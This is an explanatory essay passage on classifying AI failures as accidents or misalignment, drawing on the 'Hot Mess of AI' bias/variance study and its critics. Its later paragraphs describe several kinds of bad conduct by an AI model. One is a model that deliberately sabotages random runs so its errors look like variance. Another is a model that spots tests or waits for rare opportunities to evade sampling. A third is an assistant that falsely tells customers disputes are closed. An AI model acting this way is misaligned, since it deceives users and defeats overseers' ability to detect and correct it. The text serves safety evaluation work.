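All of this assumes that the company knows the failures are accidents. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) rejects that assumption for advanced AI. It argues that a highly capable system is a powerful optimiser and will look for edge cases itself if its aims conflict with human values, which makes every deployment a worst case. The paper calls average-case analysis "a dangerous comfort" when one such failure could be catastrophic.

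The best evidence that accidents will remain important comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same questions and tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. As models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they worry that bias would dominate in models trained towards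 a badly chosen objective.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the researchers call this variance "incoherence", which is not what the word ordinarily means. In the discussion of that post, members of the team agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, but they stood by the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

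Variance is also a poor test of whether a failure is an accident. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 20, chosen at random, would have a squared bias of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so variance would make up 95 per cent of its error. The billing assistant that always mishandles bills spanning a tariff change has no variance on those bills, yet its mistakes are accidents. One of the researchers replied to critics that a scheming model would fail consistently and so show up as bias, but this is true only if the model acts at nearly every opportunity.

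A company faces the same difficulty when it classifies individual failures. If the assistant falsely tells a customer that a dispute is closed, it may have misread a document, the customer may have pushed it into agreeing, or its training may have rewarded it for ending conversations quickly. The transcript can look the same whichever the cause. If reviewers find 40 serious failures and attribute 15 of them to manipulation, the reported accident rate falls by 38 per cent, even though the assistant is no safer.

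The company can avoid that problem by counting every failure in a random sample of real conversations, whatever its cause. The resulting rate includes the manipulation and bad habits already present in ordinary use. It leaves out attacks that nobody has tried yet, and failures by a model that recognises tests or waits for a rare opportunity. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect such a model because the model should occasionally mistake a test for the real thing, making its probability of catastrophe higher than an honest model's. But the difference may be far too small to detect by sampling.
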